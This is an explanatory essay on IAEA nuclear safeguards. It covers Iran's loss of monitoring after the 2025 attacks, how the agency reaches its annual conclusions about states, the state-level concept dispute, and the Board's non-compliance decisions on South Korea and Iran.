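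The agency's confidential report of 13 November 2026 singles out the Isfahan plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes it as stating that the agency does not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believe the plant is in a tunnel network targeted in 2025. The agency could compare the pipes at Fordow with a design it had already verified, but it has not inspected the Isfahan plant and has only Iran's notification that it exists.

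Iran argues that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the US president publicly threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran also raised concerns about confidentiality, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program. Iran says it will resume full safeguards once legal conditions and the actual situation allow it.

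The danger of attack is real, and the agency has twice stopped work because of attacks. A record of the enriched uranium's location would also help anyone planning to bomb it. But the agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany point to Grossi's statements that no technical reason prevents access. The inspections at Bushehr show that the threat does not rule out every visit, but they don't show that Iran could safely open the bombed sites, which are much more likely targets.

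### Equipment without access, and the value of being there

Continuous recording was the right method for the workshops, despite the inspector's success at Fordow, because an occasional visitor could not have counted every rotor tube that left Karaj. It failed because the agency needed Iran's permission to see the pictures, repair the cameras and replace them. If the cameras had sent their pictures to Vienna as they took them, the agency would have had a record of Karaj up to the attack, whatever happened to the storage unit. But Iran would have had to permit that too, and since February 2021 it had withheld even the data from electronic seals and enrichment monitors.

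Fordow is only one success, and nobody knows how many changes inspectors have missed. The visit worked because the inspectors had a current declaration, arrived at a time the operator could not predict, and had the right to enter and ask questions. Iran could take away much of this too, as it did when it refused entry to Karaj, rejected experienced inspectors and kept the bombed sites closed. But the agency knows immediately that it has lost access when a state turns an inspector away, whereas after the attack on Karaj it needed more than ten weeks to find out what had happened to its cameras.

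## How a year's findings become a conclusion about a state

In most states, unlike in Iran, inspectors get in, the equipment works and nothing alarming turns up, but the IAEA still has to reach a conclusion about each one every year. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, explained how his staff do this in two reports to the Board, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) and *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Some details may have changed since.

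Take a hypothetical state with two light water reactors, a plant that makes their fuel and a university laboratory. It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, and it received the broader conclusion last year.

### The group that handles the state

The Department of Safeguards has a state evaluation group for every state with a safeguards agreement. A country officer from one of the operations divisions, which carry out the inspections, leads the group. The other members are safeguards staff who know the state's kind of nuclear industry and how to verify it. Staff may see the information about a state only if their work requires it.

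Around January the state sends the agency its operators' plans for the year, including the dates of refueling, inventory counts and maintenance. The group uses them to write an annual plan of inspections and other checks. By then the group has already worked out the technically plausible routes to a weapon. The IAEA's example for a state with only a reactor is diverting spent fuel and extracting the plutonium at a secret plant. To look for such a plant, the group might plan to take environmental samples at research institutes and follow what the state's scientists publish. Our state has the broader conclusion, so the plan does not have to cover every route every year, and the group decides what can wait.

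The same group later evaluates the results. It helps that its members know why they asked for each check, but if they overlooked a route in January, they will probably have little evidence about it in December.

### What reaches the group during the year

Most of the information comes from the state's own reports and the agency's work, such as inspections, camera reviews and laboratory results. The rest comes from open sources, such as scientific papers, trade data and commercial satellite images, and from third parties, usually other governments.

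In 2014 the agency was receiving about 700,000 entries a year in accounting reports, an average of roughly 4,000 per state. Staff check each kind of information before the group relies on it. They match one state's reported exports with another's reported imports, and they compare two states' reports of joint research. They also compare a state's declared stock of depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centers, because some medical machines use the metal as shielding. A hospital machine missing from our state's accounts would be a minor inconsistency.

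The fuel plant is harder to check, because it handles uranium in bulk and no measurement is exact. Staff calculate the material unaccounted for:

beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory.

Suppose the plant started the year with 20,000 kilograms of uranium, received 50,000, shipped 49,000 and ended with 20,985. It should have ended with 21,000, so the difference is 15 kilograms. If measurement errors typically add up to about 20 kilograms, a difference of 15 is unremarkable, but the accounts would look the same if someone had removed 15 kilograms and the errors had canceled out.

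Staff therefore need to know how large the errors really are, and they estimate the operator's separately from the inspectors'. One standard method uses items that both have measured. Real differences between the items affect both sets of results, whereas each side's errors affect only its own. The covariance, which measures how far the two sets vary together, therefore estimates the real differences, and

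error variance of the operator ≈ variance of the operator's results − covariance.

If the variance is 26 for the operator's results and 29 for the inspectors', and the covariance is 25, subtracting the covariance from each variance gives error variances of about 1 and 4. If the results are in grams, the typical errors are the square roots of these, about 1 gram for the operator and 2 grams for the inspectors.

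The camera evidence reaches the group in a much more condensed form. An inspector's review of 20,000 pictures may be reduced to a one-line statement that no undeclared cask left the pond. To weigh that statement properly, the group also needs to know how the inspector set the filter, or how many events a classifier dismissed that no one reviewed.

### How the group settles a question with the state

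In May, a satellite image might show a building at the reactor site that is not on the map the state supplied under its additional protocol. The group would normally proceed in this order.

1. Staff check that the image and the map cover the same area and date.
2. The agency asks the state about the building, by telephone, email or letter.
3. If the answer is unconvincing or important enough to verify, inspectors visit the building at short notice under the additional protocol and may take environmental samples.
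4. If the question remains open, the agency increases its checks as far as the agreement allows. Where the state's information is still inadequate, it can call for a special inspection.
5. The Director General reports the matter to the Board, which can find the state in non-compliance.

Most questions end at the second or third step. The state explains that the building is a warehouse and corrects the map, and an inspector may look inside.

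When a laboratory result does not fit the state's declaration, staff first check for their own mistakes, such as a mislabeled sample, a laboratory error or contamination from another sample. This is a sensible step before questioning a government, but staff could also use such a mistake to explain away almost any unexpected particle. A second sample from the same place would help to test whether there was a mistake.

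The agency must have "addressed" every anomaly, question and inconsistency before it can draw a conclusion, but it can address a question without proving the answer. At Fordow, for example, the agency stopped asking about the highly enriched particles once Iran's account was "not inconsistent" with its data. State evaluation groups have to make the same kind of decision about much smaller matters.

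The state receives inspectors' findings before the annual conclusion. Paragraph 90 of the standard comprehensive agreement requires the agency to send the state the results of inspections and, after an inventory check, its conclusions for each accounting area. The additional protocol requires similar statements about visits made under it and any questions those visits were meant to settle. The state can dispute these statements, as Iran did over the pipework at Fordow.

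### From the group's report to the public statement

At the end of the evaluation, the group writes a state evaluation report with its analysis, findings and proposed conclusion. According to the IAEA, the report then goes through several reviews.

1. Colleagues in the operations division review it, and the division's director approves it.
2. A departmental committee and its subcommittee review it. A section in the office of the Deputy Director General for Safeguards also checks its quality.
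3. The committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General.
4. The Director General considers the recommendations and reports the conclusions for all states to the Board in the annual Safeguards Implementation Report.
5. The Board takes note of the report and authorizes publication of the Safeguards Statement, together with some background and a summary.

The full implementation report is for governments, and the public gets the Statement, which covers most states in a few standard sentences and a list of names. The Board discussed the results for 2025 in June 2026, so a question that arose in January 2025 could have been about 17 months old by then.

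The director's approval, the committee's recommendation and the Director General's decision are all human checkpoints. The Board is a much weaker checkpoint for an ordinary state, because it takes note of the report as a whole and does not judge each state's evidence. A software tool may help the group find and sort that evidence, but the IAEA's 2025 workshop on AI determined that the tool must not recommend the conclusion.

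The reviewers depend heavily on what the group chose to write. If the committee read one report for each of the 190 states under safeguards in 2024, it would have to read nearly four a week. Many would take little time because they concern states with hardly any nuclear material, but the committee could not reexamine the underlying records for the rest. It would have difficulty noticing something the group had omitted unless a member already knew the country or the quality check found the omission.

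The IAEA's description of these reviews includes no step for recording disagreement. The agency relies on structured methods and group analysis to limit any one person's bias. The department also documents departures from its procedures and looks for their causes, but an analyst can follow every procedure and still think the group has accepted a poor explanation. Reviewers presumably comment on drafts, but the description does not require anyone to pass a minority view on to the Director General. By contrast, the Board's vote count on Iran in September 2026 was public.

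### The forms of conclusion and how many states receive each

The wording depends on the agreements a state has in force and on what the agency found. The 2025 figures in the table come from the EU's statement to the Board. The rest are for 2024 and come from the IAEA's summary and a table by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA).

| Agreements in force | What the agency found | What it concluded | States |
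|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol | No sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (the broader conclusion) | 75 in 2025 (75 in 2024) |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol | No sign of diversion, but the evaluation of undeclared material and activities was still under way | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 63 in 2025 (61 in 2024) |
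| Comprehensive agreement only | No sign of diversion | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 31 in 2024 |
| Comprehensive agreement with the original small quantities protocol | The agency had no right to check | None | 15 in 2024 |
| Agreement on particular facilities or materials | No sign of diversion or misuse | The safeguarded items remained in peaceful activities | 3 in 2024 |
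| Voluntary offer by a nuclear-weapon state | No sign of diversion | Material in the selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows | 5 in 2024 |

The 63 states in the second row are in very different situations. Some may have brought their protocols into force only recently. Ukraine cannot get the broader conclusion because the war keeps the agency from verifying some of the country's declared material, although the agency found nothing there that raised a proliferation concern. Iran doesn't fit any of these rows without a qualification, because for 2025 the agency could draw no conclusion about the material Iran had previously declared at several of its facilities.

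Governments value the broader conclusion. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reports that the United Arab Emirates received it for the fourth year in a row. The head of the country's nuclear regulator said it demonstrated the strength of the regulatory framework and the country's commitment to transparency. The agency's own conclusion is narrower and concerns only whether nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. It also allows the agency to apply "integrated safeguards", a combination of measures from both agreements that usually means fewer routine inspections. By JAEA's count, 71 of the 75 states had this arrangement in 2024.

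All these conclusions rest on finding no sign of trouble, so their strength depends on how likely the year's work was to detect a problem if one existed. Suppose there was a 2 percent chance that a state had a secret program. If the agency had a 50 percent chance of detecting it and found nothing, the probability that the program existed would fall to about 1 percent. With a 90 percent chance of detection, it would fall to about 0.2 percent. The Safeguards Statement would contain the same sentence in both cases. The IAEA claims to provide only credible assurance, because absolute assurance is impossible.

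### What the Safeguards Criteria prescribed

The agency used to set the chance of detection at declared facilities by a fixed standard. Its Safeguards Criteria, developed by staff in the late 1980s and often dated to 1991, prescribed how often inspectors should visit each type of facility and how much they should check. The criteria set three levels for the probability of detecting a diversion: 90 percent (high), 50 percent (medium) and 20 percent (low). The level depended on the material and the purpose of the inspection.

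These levels translate directly into work. Suppose a pond holds 200 spent fuel assemblies, and two of them contain enough plutonium for one significant quantity. If an operator has replaced two with dummies, and inspectors always recognize a dummy when they check it, the number they need to check at random for a detection probability P is approximately

200 × (1 − √(1 − P)).

That comes to about 137 assemblies for a 90 percent chance, 59 for 50 percent and 21 for 20 percent.

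A government that knew the criteria could work out roughly what to expect, and a neighbor with the same kind of reactor and fuel could expect the same. Afterwards, staff could check whether inspectors had met the goal at each facility. Inspectors could use their judgment about individual records, but had comparatively little discretion over which facilities deserved the most attention.

They also had serious weaknesses. Their designers set the inspection goals by assuming that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, so a country with no relevant industry could require as much work as one with large laboratories. More importantly, inspectors could have met every goal at Iraq's declared sites and still missed the country's secret weapons program, which came to light in the early 1990s.

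### Judging the state as a whole

The agency responded by looking at each state's nuclear activities as a whole. Its staff wrote the first state evaluation report in 1995, and the agency drew the first broader conclusion in 1999. In 2001 it began replacing the standard facility approaches with approaches written for individual states, although the criteria, with some adjustments, still determined most of the work at declared facilities. The term "state-level concept" came into use in 2004, and by 2014 the agency had such approaches for 53 states.

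The concept lets a state evaluation group vary the frequency and intensity of checks according to six factors.

- The type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn
- The state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities
- The technical competence of its national system for accounting for nuclear material
- Whether the agency can use measures such as unannounced inspections or remote monitoring there
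- How well the state and the agency cooperate
- The agency's experience of working in the state

In our invented state, the group could recommend making fewer visits to the reactors, where cameras and seals work well, and spending the time saved on the fuel plant or the university laboratory. Under the criteria, it would have had much less freedom to do so.

For states without the broader conclusion, the criteria remained the main basis for deciding how much to inspect declared facilities. For states with it, according to the IAEA's 2013 report, staff no longer used the criteria for that decision, though they still used parts of them as guidance for particular checks, such as an inventory check at a reactor.

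### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

Russia was the most prominent critic of this change, and several other states shared its concerns. In September 2012 the General Conference, the annual meeting of all member states, asked Amano for a report. His first report was 11 pages long and led to more questions at the Board in September 2013. His staff then held six technical meetings with member states, and the supplement of August 2014 was more than 60 pages long.

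The critics mainly objected to subjectivity. A rule that sets the number of inspections for a type of reactor applies equally to friends and rivals, but politics might influence an official's judgment of how "cooperative" a state is. Amano's staff, the Secretariat, replied that they assessed all six factors objectively, did not use them to grade states, and did not consider a state's intentions when analyzing its routes to a weapon. They used "cooperation" to mean such things as whether the state submitted reports on time, gave inspectors visas and access, and answered questions.

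This answers only part of the complaint. A late report is a fact, but someone still has to decide whether it justifies another inspection. The Secretariat's definition at least makes that decision easier to challenge, because a state can point to the dates on its reports and visas. The criteria had also relied on judgment, both in the choice of detection probabilities and in the assumption that all states might have the same capabilities. Those judgments were then applied everywhere.

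The supplement also made concessions in its wording. The IAEA now called the list of six factors exhaustive, which ruled out adding a seventh without telling the Board. It listed the detection of diverted declared material first among its objectives, whereas the 2013 report had started with undeclared activities, though the supplement said the order implied no ranking. The IAEA repeated that material accounting and its on-site verification would stay at the core of the system, and that the concept gave neither the states nor the agency new rights or obligations.

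Critics also feared that the agency would treat states unequally. The Secretariat promised to use the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement and not to shift inspections from one group of states to another. But the same procedure can produce very different amounts of inspection in different states, and the amounts already differed widely in 2014.

| Group of states in 2014 | Share of safeguarded nuclear material | Share of the safeguards budget |
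|---|---|---|
| 53 under integrated safeguards | 75% | About 50% |
| 54 with both agreements but no broader conclusion | About 2% | About 8% |
| 55 with only a comprehensive agreement | 2% | More than 20% |

Per unit of nuclear material, the agency was spending at least 15 times as much on the states with only a comprehensive agreement as on those under integrated safeguards. This does not prove unfairness, because the group of 55 included Iran, whose enrichment plants needed constant attention, and a kilogram of highly enriched uranium requires far more checking than a kilogram of fresh reactor fuel. A state can also improve its position by bringing an additional protocol into force. The comparison was somewhat theoretical for Russia, because it is a nuclear-weapon state with voluntary safeguards.

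The broader conclusion partly reinforces itself, because a state that receives it gets fewer checks, which leaves the agency with less new evidence from the field when it considers the same conclusion a year later. The agency tries to compensate with unpredictable inspections, wider access and a review of all its other information. Whether this is enough depends on how well the state evaluation group has chosen which checks to drop.

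The objection to using intelligence from other governments was the hardest to answer. Such information may be valuable, but it may also be wrong or planted, and the accused state usually cannot examine the source. The IAEA replied that third-party information was a very small part of what it used, and that staff tested it before acting on it and had found some of it not credible. It added that any follow-up began with the state concerned, and that the Board would continue to hear how the agency used this information.

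Even a small amount of this information matters, because a single tip can start an investigation that lasts years. Governments with large intelligence services also share more about their rivals than about their friends, so even accurate tips could lead the agency to look harder at some countries than at others. But refusing such information would not be neutral either, because a state's own reports leave out a secret plant. The agency had told the Board in 1991 that it used material from national intelligence, long before the state-level concept had a name. As a precaution, the Secretariat treats a tip as a reason to check and looks for independent evidence before reaching a finding.

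### Whether inspectors met their goals

Critics also object that the agency has since stopped telling governments, in its Safeguards Implementation Report, whether it met its inspection goals. Under the criteria, such a figure was fairly clear because the goals were the same for each type of facility. Under an individual approach, staff set each state's goals in an internal document, so a figure of 95 percent met would be hard to interpret without knowing how demanding the goals were.

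The 2014 supplement committed the IAEA to keep reporting its performance and any difficulties in the implementation report. For each state with an individual approach, evaluators were to ask whether the annual plan covered its objectives, whether inspectors completed the plan, and whether they did so well enough to achieve what the agency intended. Goals at declared facilities would still include a probability of detection within a set time. That year the department also began looking for better performance indicators. In principle, the agency has the information to tell governments how often it fell short, even if it can no longer use one standard for every facility.

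There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this confidential, because a list of missed goals by state and facility would show a government where the checks were weakest. Totals would reveal much less. For example, the agency could publish the number of states where it fell short of a high-priority objective without naming them. The activity figures that Xinhua reported from the 2026 symposium, such as the number of seals verified, cannot replace such a total because they show how much work was done but not how much was needed. Even the EU, which supports the state-level concept, told the Board in June 2026 that it looked forward to more information about how the agency was developing and applying these approaches.

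## How the Director General and the Board handled South Korea and Iran

For most states, the annual evaluation ends with a standard sentence. When a serious question remains, the Director General can take it to the Board of Governors. By 2022 the Board had reported six states for non-compliance without ever agreeing on what the term means (Carlson, 2022, *IAEA safeguards*). Its decisions on South Korea in 2004 and on Iran in 2005 and 2025 are therefore a better guide to what the term means than any definition.

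### What the statute and the standard agreement require

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to correct any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report it to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

Paragraph 19 of the standard comprehensive agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), adds a second route. The Board may make the same report if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to nuclear weapons. The Board must consider how much assurance safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

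The Board therefore does not have to prove that a state diverted anything. According to Carlson, the negotiators of the agreement thought inspectors were unlikely to find such proof. He suggests that the Board should ask whether diversion is more likely than not, the usual standard in international fact-finding. He also argues that the word "may" does not let the Board find non-compliance without reporting it.

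A state can take most disputes about its agreement to arbitration, but paragraph 22 makes an exception for the Board's findings under paragraph 19.

Three different judgments come before any report to the Security Council.

1. Inspectors and analysts establish what happened, for example that a laboratory enriched uranium without declaring it.
2. The Director General decides whether to send the Board a special report on the state, and how to word it.
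3. The Board decides whether the facts amount to non-compliance.

The Director General has considerable discretion in practice, although on paper he only passes on what inspectors report. The agency's staff have settled some less serious cases of undeclared material without involving the Board, and the Director General can mention a problem in the annual implementation report instead of writing a special report.

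The Director General also chooses the wording of his reports. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the Department of Safeguards, compared four special reports from 2003 to 2005. The Director General wrote that Iran and Libya had breached their "obligation to comply" with their agreements, but that South Korea and Egypt had "failed to report" activities in accordance with theirs. Goldschmidt considers the first phrase a synonym for non-compliance and thinks the second also described non-compliance.

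### South Korea, 2004

In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from the shielded cells of a research reactor in Seoul. South Korea had declared nothing that would explain them. The sampling method was still new, so the agency treated the result cautiously. When it raised the matter two years later, South Korea did not admit to separating plutonium. A second set of samples confirmed the result in October 2003, and the following March South Korea acknowledged that scientists had dissolved irradiated uranium in 1982 to study how to separate the plutonium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) gives this chronology.

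The agency was also asking about laser work at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), which was developing a method that uses finely tuned lasers to give an electric charge to atoms of one isotope, so that a charged plate can collect them. South Korea refused the agency's requests to visit the laser center in December 2002 and April 2003. It let inspectors in in March 2004 but did not allow them to take samples, and it still said that the work involved no nuclear material. On 23 August 2004, in its first declaration under its new additional protocol, South Korea told the agency that KAERI scientists had enriched uranium in 2000.

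The laser experiments had produced about 200 milligrams of uranium, enriched to 10.2 percent on average and up to 77 percent. It contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms that make a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. The fuel irradiated for the 1982 experiment had contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, and the significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms. In a third, larger undeclared activity, South Korean laboratories had produced about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal in the 1980s and used a little of it in the laser experiments.

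The government said it had neither known about the experiments nor authorized them. By its account, about 14 scientists took part in the laser work and only KAERI's president had approved it. KAERI did not tell the science ministry until late June 2004, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*. David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security concluded from the near-bomb-grade material that someone must have wanted the capability to make nuclear weapons, according to Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009). A few scientists could have wanted that capability even if the government did not.

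Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, told the Board on 13 September that the failure to report these activities was "a matter of serious concern" (*Introductory Remarks by IAEA Director General Dr. Mohamed ElBaradei*, 2004). His written report in November repeated the phrase, adding that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued.

On 26 November 2004 the Board agreed on a conclusion, which its chair read out and the IAEA (2004) published. The Board shared ElBaradei's serious concern, welcomed South Korea's corrective actions and active cooperation, and asked him to report again "as appropriate". It did not vote, make a finding of non-compliance or report the case to the Security Council.

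The agency had not finished its investigation. It could not confirm how much uranium metal the laboratories had made, because South Korea had dismantled them in 1994. Samples of uranium said to come from a Korean mine turned out to be depleted uranium, a by-product of enrichment. The operating records of the plutonium experiment were missing. The agency drew the broader conclusion about South Korea for 2007, three years after the Board ended its discussion.

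### Iran, 2003 to 2006

ElBaradei first reported on Iran's undeclared work in 2003. In June he wrote that Iran "has failed to meet its obligations" to report nuclear material and declare the places where it processed and stored it. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Failed to Comply With Nuclear NPT, IAEA Reports* quotes the passage. His November report went further, describing breaches of Iran's obligation to comply and a policy of concealment. According to Goldschmidt, Iran had tested centrifuges with 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, and had used more than 800 kilograms of other uranium compounds and metal in undeclared experiments.

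The Board first responded to Iran much as it later responded to South Korea. In November 2003 it strongly deplored Iran's breaches, welcomed its offer of active cooperation and made no finding of non-compliance (IAEA 2003). A month earlier, Iran had promised the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom that it would suspend enrichment and sign an additional protocol. In return, the ministers had indicated that the Board should be able to resolve the matter itself. Goldschmidt considers Iran's promises the main reason the Board did not report Iran to the Security Council in November.

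In August 2005 Iran resumed uranium conversion, which produces the feed for enrichment, and ignored the Board's call to stop. On 24 September the Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" constituted non-compliance. Its resolution (IAEA 2005, GOV/2005/77) refers to ElBaradei's November 2003 report for the details, so the facts behind the finding were 22 months old. In the same resolution, the Board acknowledged that Iran had made good progress in correcting its breaches. The main change since the 2003 report was that Iran had partly abandoned the suspension, which the Board described as voluntary and not legally binding.

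The Board voted 22 to 1 for the finding, with Venezuela against and 12 members, including China and Russia, abstaining. South Korea voted in favor, ten months after the Board had chosen not to make such a finding against it. Observers linked India's vote in favor to its new relationship with the United States, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran feels the heat*.

The Board did not report the finding to the Security Council at once. The statute sets no deadline, and the Board put off deciding on the "timing and content" of the report. China and Russia were reluctant until 31 January 2006. That day in London, they agreed with the United States and the three European governments that the Council would take no action before ElBaradei's next report in March (Security Council Report, 2006). Four days later the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran, with five abstentions. Brazil,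 China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen had abstained on the finding but now voted in favor. Egypt, which had joined the Board since September, also voted in favor, a year after ElBaradei had reported its own undeclared activities.

The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) called the finding purely political and without legal foundation. It claimed ElBaradei had confirmed that Iran had diverted nothing from peaceful use. The Board had recorded that the agency still could not rule out undeclared material or activities in Iran, which is a much weaker statement than the ministry's claim.

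The ministry also warned that Iran would end its voluntary measures, including its application of the additional protocol, if the Board insisted on the resolution. Iran carried out this threat in February 2006, so the agency lost access as a result of reporting Iran. That December, the Security Council imposed sanctions because Iran had not suspended enrichment.

### Iran, 2025

The agency also discovered old activities in Iran long after they took place. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors took samples at three undeclared places, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, and the agency found man-made uranium particles from each. It told the Board about the first of these results in November 2019, within a year of taking the samples. The Board had waited much longer to hear about the plutonium particles from Seoul, which ElBaradei reported in his statement of September 2004, almost seven years after their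 discovery.

On 21 November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment by spring 2025. The resulting report, GOV/2025/25, opens by quoting the request. The Board complained that Iran had not taken "essential and urgent" actions and asked whether the agency could verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. "Essential and urgent" echoes paragraph 18 of the standard agreement, which lets the Board demand immediate action from a state, and the question echoes paragraph 19. The Board was thus asking the Director General for the technical answer it would need for a legal finding.

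Grossi's report of 31 May 2025 concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency had evidence of work with uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian in 2003. It believed that Varamin had been a pilot plant for processing uranium until 2003, and that Iran had later stored material and equipment from Varamin at Turquzabad. In his statement to the Board in June, Grossi listed Marivan rather than Lavisan-Shian, apparently because he began with the places where inspectors had taken samples.

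In the statement published by the IAEA, Grossi told the Board that the locations had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. He said that Iran had repeatedly failed to answer or given answers that were not technically credible, and had cleaned up the locations. The agency could not tell whether the material was still outside safeguards, so it could not call the quantity insignificant. It had done so for South Korea, where inspectors could sample the enriched uranium and put seals on the dismantled equipment. Grossi did not use the term "non-compliance" in his statement.

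On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance. Nineteen members voted in favour, China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained, and two did not vote. The Board had also found Iran non-compliant in 2005, for failing to declare its work, but the 2025 finding rested mainly on Iran's failure to explain that kind of work. Carlson had argued three years earlier that a refusal to cooperate is enough for a finding of non-compliance, because it can prevent the agency from discovering whether there was any diversion.

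### The objections of Iran, Russia and China

Iran rejected the resolution as political and without technical or legal basis. It argued that the matters were more than 20 years old, that the Board had closed the file on Iran's past activities in December 2015, and that the accusations relied on fabricated Israeli information.

The old activities still matter because Iran's agreement covers all its nuclear material, including any left over from an old program, and the agency did not know where this material was. The Board's 2015 decision could not have settled what the particles meant, because inspectors collected them four years later.

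Intelligence that outsiders can't examine may well have led the agency to the sites. But the agency found the uranium particles in its own samples, so Iran would have had to explain them even if every document behind the visits had been forged. The agency's conclusions about what happened at each site are easier to dispute than the presence of uranium, because it had to combine several kinds of information to reach them.

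China and Russia argued that the resolution was politically motivated and would damage the ongoing talks between Iran and the United States. The Western sponsors replied that Iran had already had years to answer the questions. They also said that a finding still left room for diplomacy, because the Board had again postponed its report to the Security Council.

Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iranian officials accused Grossi of providing a pretext with a biased report. Grossi answered that the decision to attack was political, and that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. The Board's vote can hardly have caused the attack, which must have taken far longer than a day to prepare, but it let defenders of the attack cite an official finding. Iran responded to the vote by announcing the enrichment plant at Isfahan.

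The Board reported Iran to the Security Council only in September 2026. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said in November that blaming Iran for the disruption of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Paragraph 19 concerns only whether the agency can verify, so the Board does not have to establish who is to blame if it can't. Carlson takes a middle position, accepting that a danger on site can justify a temporary refusal of access as long as the state tries in good faith to find another way to satisfy the agency.

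### Similar breaches with different outcomes

| Case | First sign | Board's decision | Time between them | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Particles found in November 1997 | Serious concern, no vote, 26 November 2004 | 7 years | None |
| Iran, first finding | Questions before the Board in March 2003 | Non-compliance, 22–1–12, 24 September 2005 | 2½ years | 4 months later, 27–3–5 |
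| Iran, second finding | Particles in samples from 2019 | Non-compliance, 19–3–11, 12 June 2025 | About 6 years | 15 months later, 23–3–8 |

Votes are in the order for, against and abstaining.

Critics of the Board can point to real similarities between the two cases. Both South Korea and Iran had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without declaring it, produced undeclared uranium metal, and misled inspectors. In 1982 South Korea listed fuel as still in the reactor when scientists had already dissolved it, and it later reported the same fuel as discarded and never irradiated. Goldschmidt concludes that South Korea was clearly in non-compliance, and he thinks politics played a dominant role in the Board's decision. The Board had not yet made a formal finding against Iran, whose violations were much more serious, and South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's nuclear program.

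The two cases also differed in important ways. Iran was building an enrichment plant large enough to matter militarily, whereas South Korea had run a handful of laboratory experiments. Goldschmidt himself accepts that there was no sign of military involvement in South Korea and no reason to conclude that its government had a policy of concealment.

These differences justify treating Iran more severely, but they do not explain the timing. The Board had ElBaradei's full account of Iran's breaches in November 2003 and made no finding of non-compliance. It made one in 2005, after Iran had corrected many of those breaches but resumed conversion. If the Board had based its decision on Iran's cooperation in correcting breaches, it would have had less reason to make the finding in 2005 than in 2003. The Board appears to have held the finding in reserve, to use if Iran broke off its deal with the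 Europeans.

Carlson offers a legal explanation for South Korea. He defines non-compliance as a material breach, meaning a violation of a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. A failure to declare nuclear material creates a presumption that the state may be diverting it, but the state can rebut this presumption by cooperating. Carlson thinks South Korea's failures reflected poor training, weak regulation and a poor safeguards culture. Timing is again a problem for this account, because in November 2004 the agency was still checking whether South Korea's declarations were complete. By Carlson's reasoning, the Board could have kept the matter on its agenda until the agency had finished.

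### Fixed criteria or political judgment

Goldschmidt proposes that the Board treat any special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General explicitly writes otherwise. He also lists clear cases, including these four.

- A state diverts nuclear material or fails to declare it.
- It produces nuclear material without declaring it.
- It obstructs inspectors or interferes with their equipment.
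- It starts to build a nuclear facility, or changes the design of one, without telling the agency.

Governments could then no longer avoid the label by choosing a milder phrase, and an accused state would find it harder to claim that the agency had invented a rule just for its case. South Korea and Egypt would both have met the first criterion.

The list would also cover much smaller matters. Iran's unannounced change to the pipes at Fordow would count under the last criterion. A literal reading of the third might include the Canadian operator's refusal in April 2024 to let inspectors near fresh fuel it was trying to keep clean. Nobody would want the Security Council to consider that incident, so someone still has to judge how serious a breach is. Goldschmidt leaves room for that judgment. He would let the Director General decide when lesser problems have accumulated enough to deserve a special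 report, and he accepts that the Board need not make a formal finding if the circumstances do not warrant one.

The proposal would therefore move some discretion from the Board to the Director General, who would come under more pressure. South Korean officials reportedly urged ElBaradei not to disclose the enrichment in his report, according to Global Issues. He disclosed it, but governments would have even more reason to lobby if a special report automatically meant non-compliance. Goldschmidt replies that the agency's staff would not risk hiding a breach that might later prove to be part of a secret program. His argument is more convincing for large breaches than for borderline ones.

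The best argument for leaving the decision to a political body is that governments have to live with the effects of a finding, which can be serious. By waiting in 2003, the Board helped the Europeans obtain a suspension of enrichment and much wider access for inspectors. A rule that forced an immediate finding might have prevented both. But under Paragraph 19 of the agreement, the Board must consider a state's reassurances because they bear on whether the agency can verify the state's declarations. The paragraph does not mention consequences such as embarrassing a partner in other negotiations.

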